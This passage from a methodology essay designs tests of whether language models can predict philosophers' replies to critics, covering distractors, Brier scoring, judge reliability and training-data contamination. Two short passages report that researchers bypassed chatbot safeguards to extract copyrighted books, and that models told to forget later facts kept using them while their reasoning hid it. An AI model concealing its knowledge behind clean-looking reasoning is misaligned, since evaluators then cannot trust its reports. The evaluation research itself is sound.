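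### Picking the real reply from a line-up

In the multiple-choice task, the predictor sees the real reply beside several distractors and says which is real. With four candidates, someone guessing at random will be right 25% of the time. A test with Daniel Dennett's answers used five candidates. Scoring is easy, but the task measures recognition, which is less demanding than prediction. Someone who would never have predicted that Moore would call his own argument inconclusive might still recognise the passage as his.

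Models can also recognise right answers without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model on the answer options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, including extra wrong answers written by a language model, it scored 41%, against 10% for guessing. The extra wrong answers seem to have made the right ones easier to spot.

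Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, studied how larger models answer from the options alone by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. One hidden question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The model chose the engine because the other three belonged in a kitchen, and this was the correct answer. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model answered incorrectly. More often, though, models inferred the missing question and answered it, which takes real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses this distinction. It flags a question if models can answer it from the options alone but guess the question incorrectly.

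A study of replies can run similar checks. The predictor is first given only the candidate replies, then the candidates with the critic's essay, and finally everything, including the thinker's earlier writings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model picks the real reply 60% of the time without Moore's books and 63% of the time with them. The books would then have added only three percentage points, even though 63% is well above the 25% expected by chance.

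### Where distractors come from

The thinker's other replies are the obvious source of distractors. They are written in the same voice but usually address a different subject. If Stevenson's objection is about disagreement and only one candidate mentions disagreement, a reader who has never heard of Moore can pick out the correct reply. Researchers can reduce this problem by taking distractors from replies to other critics of the same doctrine and removing names and distinctive examples. Einstein's replies to several physicists about quantum theory would suit this method better than Moore's replies on ethics and on perception.

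*Replies by other thinkers* can cover the same subject as the real reply. Brand Blanshard also criticised the view that ethical words express attitudes, so a passage of his could be offered alongside Moore's. But the predictor can then ignore the argument and pick the passage that sounds like Moore.

*A model* can write distractors that address the exact objection in a passable imitation of the thinker, and researchers can request one for each stance code. But the predictor may pick the right answer only because it is the one candidate a human wrote. Testing the distractors on human readers would not rule this out. Wang and colleagues asked 360 people to tell a person's real message from a model's imitation. In the chats, people mistook the best model's imitation for the real message 57% of the time. Another model, acting as judge, did at least as well as people in most comparisons.

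### How a text gives its author away

By November 2026, models were very good at recognising authors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. A list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews from 55% to 76%.

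A line-up is much easier than this, because the predictor only has to pick out Moore's text from four. Moore is also far better known than most conference reviewers, and fame helps a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it described as very familiar.

Desai and colleagues also tried to separate subject from style. They gave Opus 5.5 either five topic keywords or the title and abstract from each of 34 recent papers on language technology. They asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, and counted an answer as correct if either was an author. Opus 5.5 was correct for 12% of the papers with the keywords and 53% with the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was correct for 76%. The tasks differ slightly, so these figures show only roughly how much each kind of clue adds, but a short summary of the argument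 reveals much more about an author than a few topic words do.

References to one's own work are an even stronger clue. Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own papers in public reviews, and 17% of those who didn't. Thinkers often refer to their own books when answering critics, so researchers need to remove phrases such as "as I argued in *Principia Ethica*" from every candidate answer.

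### Whether neutral prose hides the author

Researchers could have one model rewrite all the candidates, including the real reply, in the same plain prose, but this helps only partly. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. Accuracy in identifying the author fell from about 41% to 15% on one set of private reviews. But for 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model named the right author for 32 before rewriting and for an average of 27.5 afterwards. The thinkers in replies volumes are more like those authors than like the reviewers.

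Rewriting does even less to disguise distractors that a model invented, because the ideas stay the same. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses an outline of a text to try to tell whether a person or a model thought of its content. In one test, people wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of model-written stories. An ordinary detector of AI prose flagged 8% of these, while IdeaLens flagged 68%. IdeaLens also tends to treat specific sources and admitted drawbacks as signs of a human author. A model asked to write "a reply by Moore" might well leave out odd details like his guest who wants to play poker while another wants to hear a record.

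After a neutral rewrite, every candidate is in a model's prose, and the predictor has to find the one with human ideas. In a nearly identical test by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 correctly identified human ideas in 99% of cases and AI ideas in 89% when the text was in AI prose. Those documents averaged about 750 words, and a two-sentence summary would probably reveal less. I still would not rely on distractors that a model made up, even after rewriting.

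A better method is to build distractors from the thinker's own reasoning. A scholar who knows Moore could take arguments he used against other critics, restate each as an answer to Stevenson, and rewrite every candidate, including the real reply, as two plain sentences of similar length. Every candidate would then be on the right subject and draw on Moore's own reasoning. Some of the borrowed arguments would fit Stevenson's objection badly, and a predictor could rule them out for that reason. Judging fit is fairly close to the skill the study is meant to measure, but the run without Moore's books would still show how much of the score came from bad fit alone.

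### Giving probabilities for the stance codes

The next task is to assign a probability to each stance code. It measures whether the predictor can identify which objections a thinker will accept, and with appropriate confidence. A model can score well without drawing on the thinker's work if it learns how often thinkers in general reject objections, or that mildly worded objections attract concessions. Researchers can test for this by replacing Moore's books with Russell's. If the forecast for Moore barely changes, it didn't depend on what Moore wrote.

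Simple accuracy is a poor measure here. Suppose a thinker rejects 80 of 100 objections. A model that predicts the right code 75% of the time would be less accurate than always predicting "rejection", which would be right 80% of the time.

Work on peer review gives some idea of how hard such forecasts are. In *GoodPoint*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a paper's authors would accept a reviewer's criticism or rebut it. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall (both defined below), was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Predicting the kind of rebuttal seems to be much harder. *Defend* reports a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.20 on this task, though it used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model by current standards.

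A score for probabilities should reward a forecaster who is rightly unsure over one who is confidently wrong. The usual choice comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to judge forecasts. In the version for several categories, the Brier score of one forecast is

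Brier score = Σ (fₖ − oₖ)²

where fₖ is the probability given to code k, and oₖ is 1 for the code that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible one, which gives a probability of 1 to a code that didn't occur, scores 2.

Suppose a reply turns out to be a partial concession. The table compares an invented model forecast with an invented base rate, which is the share of comparable replies that received each code.

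| Stance code | Outcome | Model | Squared gap | Base rate | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.40 | 0.1600 |
| Charge of misreading | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Partial concession | 1 | 0.15 | 0.7225 | 0.20 | 0.6400 |
| Full concession | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| No answer | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.0400 | 1.00 | 0.8750 |

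The model's skill is its improvement on the base rate:

skill = 1 − (model's score / base rate's score) = 1 − (1.04 / 0.875) ≈ −0.19

A skill of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the base rate. The model scored below 0 on this reply, so it did worse than a forecaster who had read nothing by the thinker.

The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to shade their probabilities. If the true chance of each code is pₖ, the expected score is

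Σ (fₖ − pₖ)² + Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

The forecaster controls only the left-hand sum, which is smallest when every fₖ equals pₖ. A model that estimates a 50% chance of rejection therefore scores best, on average, by reporting 50%.

The score ignores how close the codes are to one another. When the reply is a partial concession, probability placed on full concession earns nothing, even though full concession was a better guess than "no answer". Researchers can also score the simpler forecast that the thinker will concede something. Here the model gave that a probability of 0.20, and the base rate was 0.25.

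### Why one case proves little

If the thinker had rejected the objection, the same forecasts would have scored 0.34 for the model and 0.475 for the base rate. The model's skill would have been about +0.28 instead of −0.19, with no change in the model's information about the thinker.

If the model's probabilities were exactly right, then over a long run of similar cases the thinker would reject half of the objections, make a partial concession to 15%, and so on. The model would average 0.66 and the base rate 0.675, a long-run skill of about 0.02. But the model scores better than the base rate only when the reply is a rejection, so even with the best possible forecasts it would score worse in half of the individual cases.

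Researchers should add up the scores over all the pairs and calculate skill once from the two totals. Averaging the skill from each pair would be misleading, because a pair on which the base rate scores close to zero can produce a very large negative number that outweighs the rest.

### Listing the reply points

In the third task the predictor writes out the claims and arguments it expects, and judges compare them with the reply points that coders found. This measures whether it can foresee the thinker's reasoning. The two basic measures are

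precision = predicted points that match a real one / all predicted points

recall = real points that the forecast matched / all real points

Moore makes at least four points in his answer on disagreement: his argument was inconclusive, he is inclined both ways, he had always understood disagreement without contradiction, and calling an act right implies approval without asserting it. Suppose a model predicted five points, and two matched because it predicted that Moore would grant the argument was inconclusive and would separate implying from asserting. Its precision would be 2/5, or 0.40, and its recall 2/4, or 0.50.

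A model can raise its recall by listing everything Moore might say. In the Reddit tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5's answers covered a lot of what people had said, probably because the answers were so long, but they didn't sound like those people. Mun and colleagues dealt with this by drawing five points at random from each model's output. Here it is better to tell the predictor in advance that it can give only five points, because it then has to choose the ones that matter most to the thinker.

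Vagueness is harder to control. "Moore will clarify his view of disagreement" would match almost any reply he could have written. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of vagueness in a similar task. Models read recent papers in a field and proposed up to five ideas, and a judge checked whether later papers had pursued them. Another model, which had not seen the later papers, rated how general each idea was. The judge found matches for 20.5% of the most specific ideas and 40.6% of the most general. Differences between the models and topics may explain part of the gap, but it is large enough that a study of replies should also rate each forecast's specificity before comparing it with the reply. Each point in the reply should also count only once, so that three versions of the same prediction don't count as three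 matches.

A predictor can also score well by copying, because thinkers repeat their old arguments and critics often guess the answer they will get, as Stevenson did when he guessed what Moore could not conceive of. Coders should mark each point in the actual reply that already appears in the thinker's earlier work or the critic's essay, and report recall separately for the rest. Recall on these new points will probably be low. When Mun and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to criticise papers, only 13% of its points matched a criticism that several human reviewers had raised and the papers' authors had accepted and acted on.

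### Checking the judges

Scoring a forecast means deciding whether it matches the actual reply, for example whether "Moore will admit his argument fails" matches "Moore says his argument was inconclusive". Two people who know the field should independently judge a random sample of these comparisons, without knowing which predictor wrote each forecast. A model then judges the same sample. If it agrees with each person about as well as they agree with each other, it can judge the rest.

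Model judges do much better when they can see the right answer. Chandak and colleagues compared DeepSeek V3's judgements on difficult mathematics problems with a reliable automatic check. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.72 when it had to decide for itself whether an answer was right, and 0.98 when it had a correct answer to compare it with. In a replies study the judge always has the real reply, so it never has to decide whether Moore was right. But philosophical points are harder to match than mathematical answers. Criticisms of scientific papers are a closer comparison, and Mun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's matches of these agreed fairly well with human ones, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.91.

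Human judges may disagree with each other, however. In an earlier round of the work by Li and colleagues, eight people judged whether papers matched forecasts, and their agreement was only 0.135 on a version of kappa for several judges. Comparing a model with people who disagree that much can't show that the model is accurate. A replies study that gets a similar figure needs to define a match more tightly before looking for a better judge.

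The choice of human raters matters too. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with ratings from three experts and from five crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. The model's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, because they agreed well with one another. Their ratings depended mostly on which article they were reading, while the experts' ratings also depended on which program had written the summary. The experts had seen one another's first scores before rating again, so the panels differed in more than expertise. Even so, a claim that a model judge agrees with humans means little unless we know which humans. For Moore, I would want raters who teach ethics and can tell "implies" from "asserts".

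A second model is not a substitute for these people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models with human raters and found that the models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the people, and that both gave higher scores than the people. Larger models may not solve this, because research cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The same paper cites evidence that using a panel of smaller models from different companies as judges can reduce bias.

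A model judge can agree with human judges on most points and still seriously distort a predictor's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sample contains 100 predicted points and human judges find 10 real matches. A model judge accepts those 10 and wrongly accepts 9 of the other 90. It agrees with the human judges on 91% of the points but nearly doubles the predictor's measured precision, from 0.10 to 0.19. Researchers should therefore report false matches and missed matches separately for each predictor, because a judge that is lenient towards long, fluent answers will favour some predictors over others. They can also mix in points predicted for a different critic's objection, and if the judge matches many of these, it is accepting matches too readily.

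### Answering yes-or-no questions

For the last task, people who have read the reply write yes-or-no questions about it, such as "Does Moore say that his argument was inconclusive?", and the predictor gives each a probability of "yes". The task measures knowledge of particular claims. The question writers settle the answers in advance, so no judge has to match one wording with another. They have to finish before seeing any forecast, because otherwise they may unintentionally ask about things a model got right.

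A predictor can exploit the way people write such questions. People who write questions from a reply naturally ask about what is in it, so most of the answers will be "yes", and a model that always answers "yes" will do well. To prevent this, half of the questions should have the answer "no". Odd details also give away the answer, since nobody would ask whether Moore mentions a guest who wants to play poker unless he did. Writers can pair each such question with one about an equally odd detail that isn't in the reply, such as two bidders who want the same painting.

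The answer to a question can be "no" because the thinker denied the claim or because he didn't mention it. The answer to "Does Moore say that Stevenson gave a positive argument for his view?" is "no" because Moore said the opposite, but the answer to "Does Moore appeal to common sense?" might be "no" only because he ran short of space. Question writers should label the two kinds so that researchers can report them separately.

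The predictor should see one question at a time, because a list of ten would reveal the outline of the reply. The Brier score works here as well, with two categories instead of five. A predictor that always answers 0.5 will score 0.5, so any higher score is worse than giving even odds every time. As with the line-up, researchers should repeat the task without the thinker's writings to see how well the predictor does from the questions alone.

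### Scoring the stance and the reasons separately

A model can correctly predict that a thinker will reject a critic's argument but get the reason wrong. Einstein, for example, rejected Lemaître's defence of the cosmological constant because he considered the constant a needless complication. A model might predict the rejection with 90% confidence but also predict that Einstein would object that nobody could measure the constant. Its stance forecast would score very well, and its reply points would score zero. If researchers averaged the two scores, this model would look the same as one that was moderately good at both tasks.

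A model might also do the opposite and predict most of Moore's points about disagreement and implied approval, but wrongly predict that they would lead him to reject Stevenson's objection. Misjudging how far the objection would move Moore is a different mistake from failing to predict how he argues, but it is a serious one for anyone who hopes to predict what a thinker would believe after more reflection.

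A wrong stance forecast tends to lower the score for reply points too, because a model that predicts a rejection will list reasons for rejecting. To separate the two errors, researchers can record the original forecasts, then open a fresh session, tell the model the real stance code, and ask for the reply points again. If recall rises sharply, the model could predict how Moore would defend a partial concession but not that he would make one. If recall stays low, the model couldn't predict his reasons even when given his stance.

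Neither score should include credit for sounding like the thinker. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write Reddit comments in the style of particular users, giving it only a username and the name of the forum. For 45% of the users it knew well and had already recognised from their real comments, it later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user. It had no objection to answer and no information about the user's recent opinions, so this result shows only that it had learned how the person writes. A forecast in Moore's fussy, italicised prose may likewise seem more convincing because it sounds like him. Researchers can guard against this by asking for the reply points in plain sentences.

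## Making sure the model has not already seen the reply

A model trained on Moore's reply can do well on all four tasks from memory rather than by predicting. The danger is greatest with the famous volumes. Libraries have held them for eighty years and scans of some are online, so developers may have trained models on the books themselves. Leaving the books out of the training data wouldn't be enough, because reviews, lectures and encyclopedia entries summarize the best-known replies.

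Contamination usually raises a model's score, but it can also lower it. A model that has learned only that Moore soon went back to his old position may wrongly predict that he rejected the criticism in his printed reply.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Researchers measure memorisation by giving a model some text from a book and checking whether it continues in the author's words. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this with 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. The team cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as a prompt, and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly:

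p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here pₜ is the probability the model gives to the t-th token of the real text, given everything before it. The product of these probabilities, p, is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time. The team counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. In a novel published after the models' training, only the copyright notice and popular quotations reached that level.

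Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. But most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. Albert Camus's philosophical essay *The Myth of Sisyphus* fell between these extremes.

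Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but they don't always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They first had to get round the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10%.

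A replies volume is far less famous than *Harry Potter*, so I expect models to recite little of it. But other texts in their training data may quote its best-known lines. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It could still reproduce a few passages from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, which turned out to be quotations from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. A model could easily have learned Moore's "honest statement of my present attitude" from a quotation too.

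A researcher might fine-tune a model on Moore's early books, giving it a short round of extra training on them, to predict Moore better. This adds a further risk, because fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from other books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial-grade models to expand plot summaries into full prose, then tested them on books left out of the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of each test book by their measure, and never more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than thirty unrelated authors.

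Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects the 85–90% figure because it counts any match of five words anywhere in the book, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, and because the summaries in the prompts may have leaked some of the wording. The usual minimum length for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Liu and colleagues report two controls using unrelated books, but Cooper thinks the paper lacks the controls needed to show how many matches were accidental. Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports part of this criticism. In the tests on unrelated authors, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of fifty or more.

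Cooper accepts, however, that the long runs are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring out text a model learned earlier. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of at least fifty words covered 69% of the book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* therefore shows that a model can pass a memory test before fine-tuning and fail it afterwards, though not how much of a typical book fine-tuning would bring out. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) similarly found that having seen a test of mathematics problems made little difference to a model at first but gave it an advantage after further training. Researchers should test the exact version of the model they plan to use.

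### Five checks, and what each can miss

The quickest check is to give the model the opening of a passage from the reply and ask it to continue. If it produces the next 37 words or more, it has almost certainly seen them. The passage shouldn't contain quotations, because a model could have learned those from the critic's essay or the thinker's earlier books. A failure to continue is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the reply, because safeguards may have blocked the text or the opening may have been too short. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the measured share of the book that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The check also can't detect a model that remembers only the gist of the reply.

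To check whether the model knows the gist of a reply, researchers can ask it how Moore answered Stevenson, without supplying Stevenson's essay. The model might guess correctly, so they should also ask about philosophers who never wrote for the volume and see how often it invents a plausible reply. But a model can fail to answer a question and still hold the information. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model called talkie correctly explained and dated 2.9% of historical events from its period before its developers trained it to converse, and 34.5% afterwards. It presumably had most of that knowledge before the training. A model might also recall a reply when given the critic's essay, even if it couldn't when given only the critic's name.

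The next check compares well-known exchanges with obscure ones. If a model predicts Moore's answer to Stevenson far better than his answers to less famous contributors, it may have memorized the answer. But it may also have been helped by the many later explanations of Stevenson's objection. Some replies are famous because they surprised people, which should make them harder to predict. That difficulty could offset the advantage from memorization and hide contamination. Comparing small and large models helps a little. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites evidence that contamination raised scores about 2.5 times as much in a model with eight billion weights as in one with a billion. If a larger model is better only on the famous exchanges, memorization is a likely reason.

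Researchers can also compare exchanges from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, but later exchanges may be harder to predict. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by giving the same questions about current affairs to two models with different cutoffs. For questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the later cutoff, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. (Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25 on this version of the scale, which counts only the "yes" probability.) On questions settled after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. DeepSeek's earlier advantage therefore seems to have come from having the outcomes in its training data. A replies study could make the same comparison with a symposium published between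 two models' cutoffs.

Finding no difference wouldn't show that the model hasn't seen the replies, though. *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop after the cutoff on questions written by a language model, even when the questions came from papers that were provably in the training data. In forecasting research topics, Li and colleagues found a difference of 1.6 percentage points between an earlier and a later period, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5. They declined to call their test uncontaminated, because the two periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty.

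The last check is to alter the objection. Suppose Stevenson had agreed that the two men contradict each other, and had objected instead that an act can be right without producing the best results. Moore's remarks about being inclined both ways would then make no sense as an answer. If the model still predicts them, it is repeating the reply from memory. Scholars should decide in advance which points in the real reply would no longer fit, because a thinker might reasonably give the same answer to a slightly different objection. The check can miss a capable model that predicts the original reply from memory but adapts its forecast when the objection changes. Nobody can score the altered forecast for accuracy either, because Moore never answered that objection.

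Before using any of these checks, researchers should try them on replies the model can't have seen, to learn how often they give false alarms. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) did this with models whose training data it controlled. Two of its six set-ups failed the false-alarm test, and it left them out of its main analysis.

Contamination also distorts comparisons between predictors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked language models on 208 forecasting questions, then on the 94 that were uncontaminated. The two rankings correlated at only 0.53, and Claude Opus fell from second to ninth.

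### Telling the model to forget

One possible solution is an instruction in the prompt. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested a prompt stating that the model's memory ended on a certain date and that it must assume it had never learned anything later, however familiar it felt. A study of Moore could set that date at the end of 1941.

In the current-affairs experiment, Li and colleagues tried a similar instruction on nine models and 477 questions. It removed only 48% of the advantage the models had on questions whose answers they had probably seen. The problem wasn't visible in the models' written reasoning. For models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of that reasoning was free of later facts, yet these models kept a larger advantage than the others. A model could likewise argue from *Principia Ethica* to a concession it already knew about, and a reader couldn't tell from the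 argument that it had known.

### Leaks in the material supplied

Researchers can also reveal the reply through the texts they give the predictor. The autobiography is an obvious risk, so it is safest to leave it out, or to run the test with and without it. Later editions of earlier books are also a risk, since a new preface or footnote may adopt the point that the thinker conceded. The predictor should get the edition that existed when the thinker wrote the reply.

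Editorial material can also reveal the content of a reply. Schilpp reports that Russell thought over half his critics had misunderstood him, and a predictor with that information would expect charges of misreading. Anyone who saw Parfit's chapter title "Railton's Resolution of our Disagreements" on a contents page would forecast agreement. If a critic revised the essay after seeing the reply, the essay may contain part of the answer. A simple precaution is to search everything in the predictor's folder for runs of ten or more words that also appear in the reply, then have someone read each match.

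Web search should be off, because limiting it by date doesn't reliably keep out later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the date limit, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. A model given only pages without leaks had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%. With the pages that leaked most, its score improved to 0.11.

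Some of these pages had changed since their first publication, and others carried links to newer articles or the wrong date. Missing information could also be a clue. From a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war, the model could infer that none had happened. The order of search results can also reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a search for "October 7", with results limited to before 2022, prominently showed articles about conflict in the Middle East. A search for Moore and disagreement might similarly favour the passages that his reply later made famous.

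### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before 1942 can't have seen what Moore wrote that year, which makes the early Library volumes attractive again. Of the seven published from 1939 to 1949, the five on Dewey, George Santayana, Moore, Russell and Einstein contain a written reply.

Several such models now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model released in April 2026 with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. TypewriterLM, by Luo and colleagues, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on text up to 1913. Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, fits the volumes best. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, it comes in versions that stop at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The 1939 version would suit Moore and Russell, and the 1946 version would suit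 Einstein. According to the same summary, the team will release the models, and in *History LLMs* Göttlich, Loibner and Voth promise more details of how they trained them. StoriesLM has cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, but it has only 110 million weights and is better suited to filling in missing words than to writing a reply.

These models are weak. Luo and colleagues compared some of them with modern ones on two multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions. Random guessing gets about 25% on both.

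| Model | Training text ends by | Weights | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 36.1% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 49.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 48.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 65.9% | 51.6% |

Talkie, the strongest of the old-text models in the comparison, performs about as well as a much smaller model from 2019. In April its developers said they hoped to release a much larger version that summer, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter version as one of the largest models of its kind.

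They can't process much text at once either. A copy of the model, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, has a listed limit of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. At 400 words a page, that is less than four pages, while the average essay on Russell is 31 pages long. TypewriterLM can process about 15 pages.

A line-up would suit such a model better than a written forecast. Researchers could give it a short statement of the objection, followed by each candidate reply in turn, and measure how surprising each one is:

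bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

The candidate with the lowest figure is the model's choice. Some candidates will score low only because they use common words, so researchers should also measure each candidate without the objection and see whose figure falls most when the objection is added. The candidates should also be written in the style of the period. When Luo and colleagues rewrote modern test items in an older style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%.

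Even these models were trained on some text from after their cutoffs. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany, despite its 1930 cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to journals that libraries had catalogued under the year of their first issue. A volume mentioning the Civil Rights Act of 1964 got past a 1913 limit this way. *Mind*, where Stevenson published his early articles, began in 1876, so volumes misdated to that year could include those articles and later discussions of Moore's reply.

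We would learn very little if one of these models failed to predict Moore's replies, because it may be too weak to follow the argument. Success would be strong evidence that the model had worked out the replies rather than remembered them, provided the checks found no leaks.

### Symposia newer than the model

Using exchanges published after a model's cutoff lets researchers test much stronger models, but it leaves them with few exchanges to test on. Kelly's reply in *Philosophical Studies* answers only three critics, so a study would need many symposia of that size. No such exchanges exist at the time of a model's cutoff, and they accumulate only as thinkers publish. By the time there are enough, developers have usually released a better model that may have trained on them. The Kornblith volume of September 2025 may already be unusable with the latest models.

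One option is to keep an old model and wait for new exchanges to be published. This works with downloadable weights but is risky with commercial models, because companies withdraw them. By late November 2025, Ahmed and colleagues could no longer find Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's chat application, less than three months after telling the company about their results.

The publication date can also be misleading, because the thinker may have posted the reply as a draft or given it as a talk a year earlier. Researchers should ask the thinker when he or she first shared it with anyone.

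Models with yearly training cutoffs would make somewhat older exchanges usable as tests. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) describes a series built for economic research, with a version for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a similar family. In the first series, the 2014 version could be tested on the Putnam volume of 2015, and the 2016 version on Parfit's replies of 2017. The largest models in that series have four billion weights. The 2024 version scored 72.2% on HellaSwag, close to the 76.0% of Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size. On ARC-Challenge it scored only 35.1%, compared with Gemma's 54.9%. After instruction training, it averaged about 31% on a test of following simple instructions. Like talkie, these models read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

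### Forecasts lodged before the reply exists

The cleanest design is to make the forecast before the thinker starts writing the reply. An editor sends the finished essays to the researchers and the thinker at the same time. The researchers run the predictors and deposit the final forecasts somewhere public that records the date. A file on their own computer isn't enough, because outsiders can't check when it was saved. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* calls its own plans "predeclared" rather than "pre-registered" because they were never put in a public registry.

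This design works with the newest models and needs no test for memorised replies. But an editor, several critics and the thinker must all agree to take part, and those who agree may be unusually relaxed about criticism. It is also slow. Haslanger's lectures took about five years to become a book, though a journal symposium should be much quicker. At Münster, the researchers would have to register their forecasts before the colloquium, because the guest may answer the objections aloud there.

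The thinker must not see the forecasts before finishing the reply. Someone who learns that a model predicted a concession may withhold it out of pride, or may borrow a good argument from the forecast. Researchers should also ask whether the thinker used a language model to draft the reply. If so, a similar model's forecast could match the reply because the two models produce similar arguments, and researchers would learn little about the thinker from the match.

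Although this takes more trouble, a living thinker, unlike Moore, can fill out a private questionnaire when the reply is finished, saying whether each concession was sincere and what they left out for lack of space.

I would use the famous volumes mainly to practise coding and to find out where models fail. If a model that was probably trained on text about Moore's reply still can't identify which objection moved him, that is a bad sign for its forecasts about anyone else. I would rely on recent symposia and lodged forecasts for evidence that a model can predict, even if there are few of them.

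### Copyright and consent

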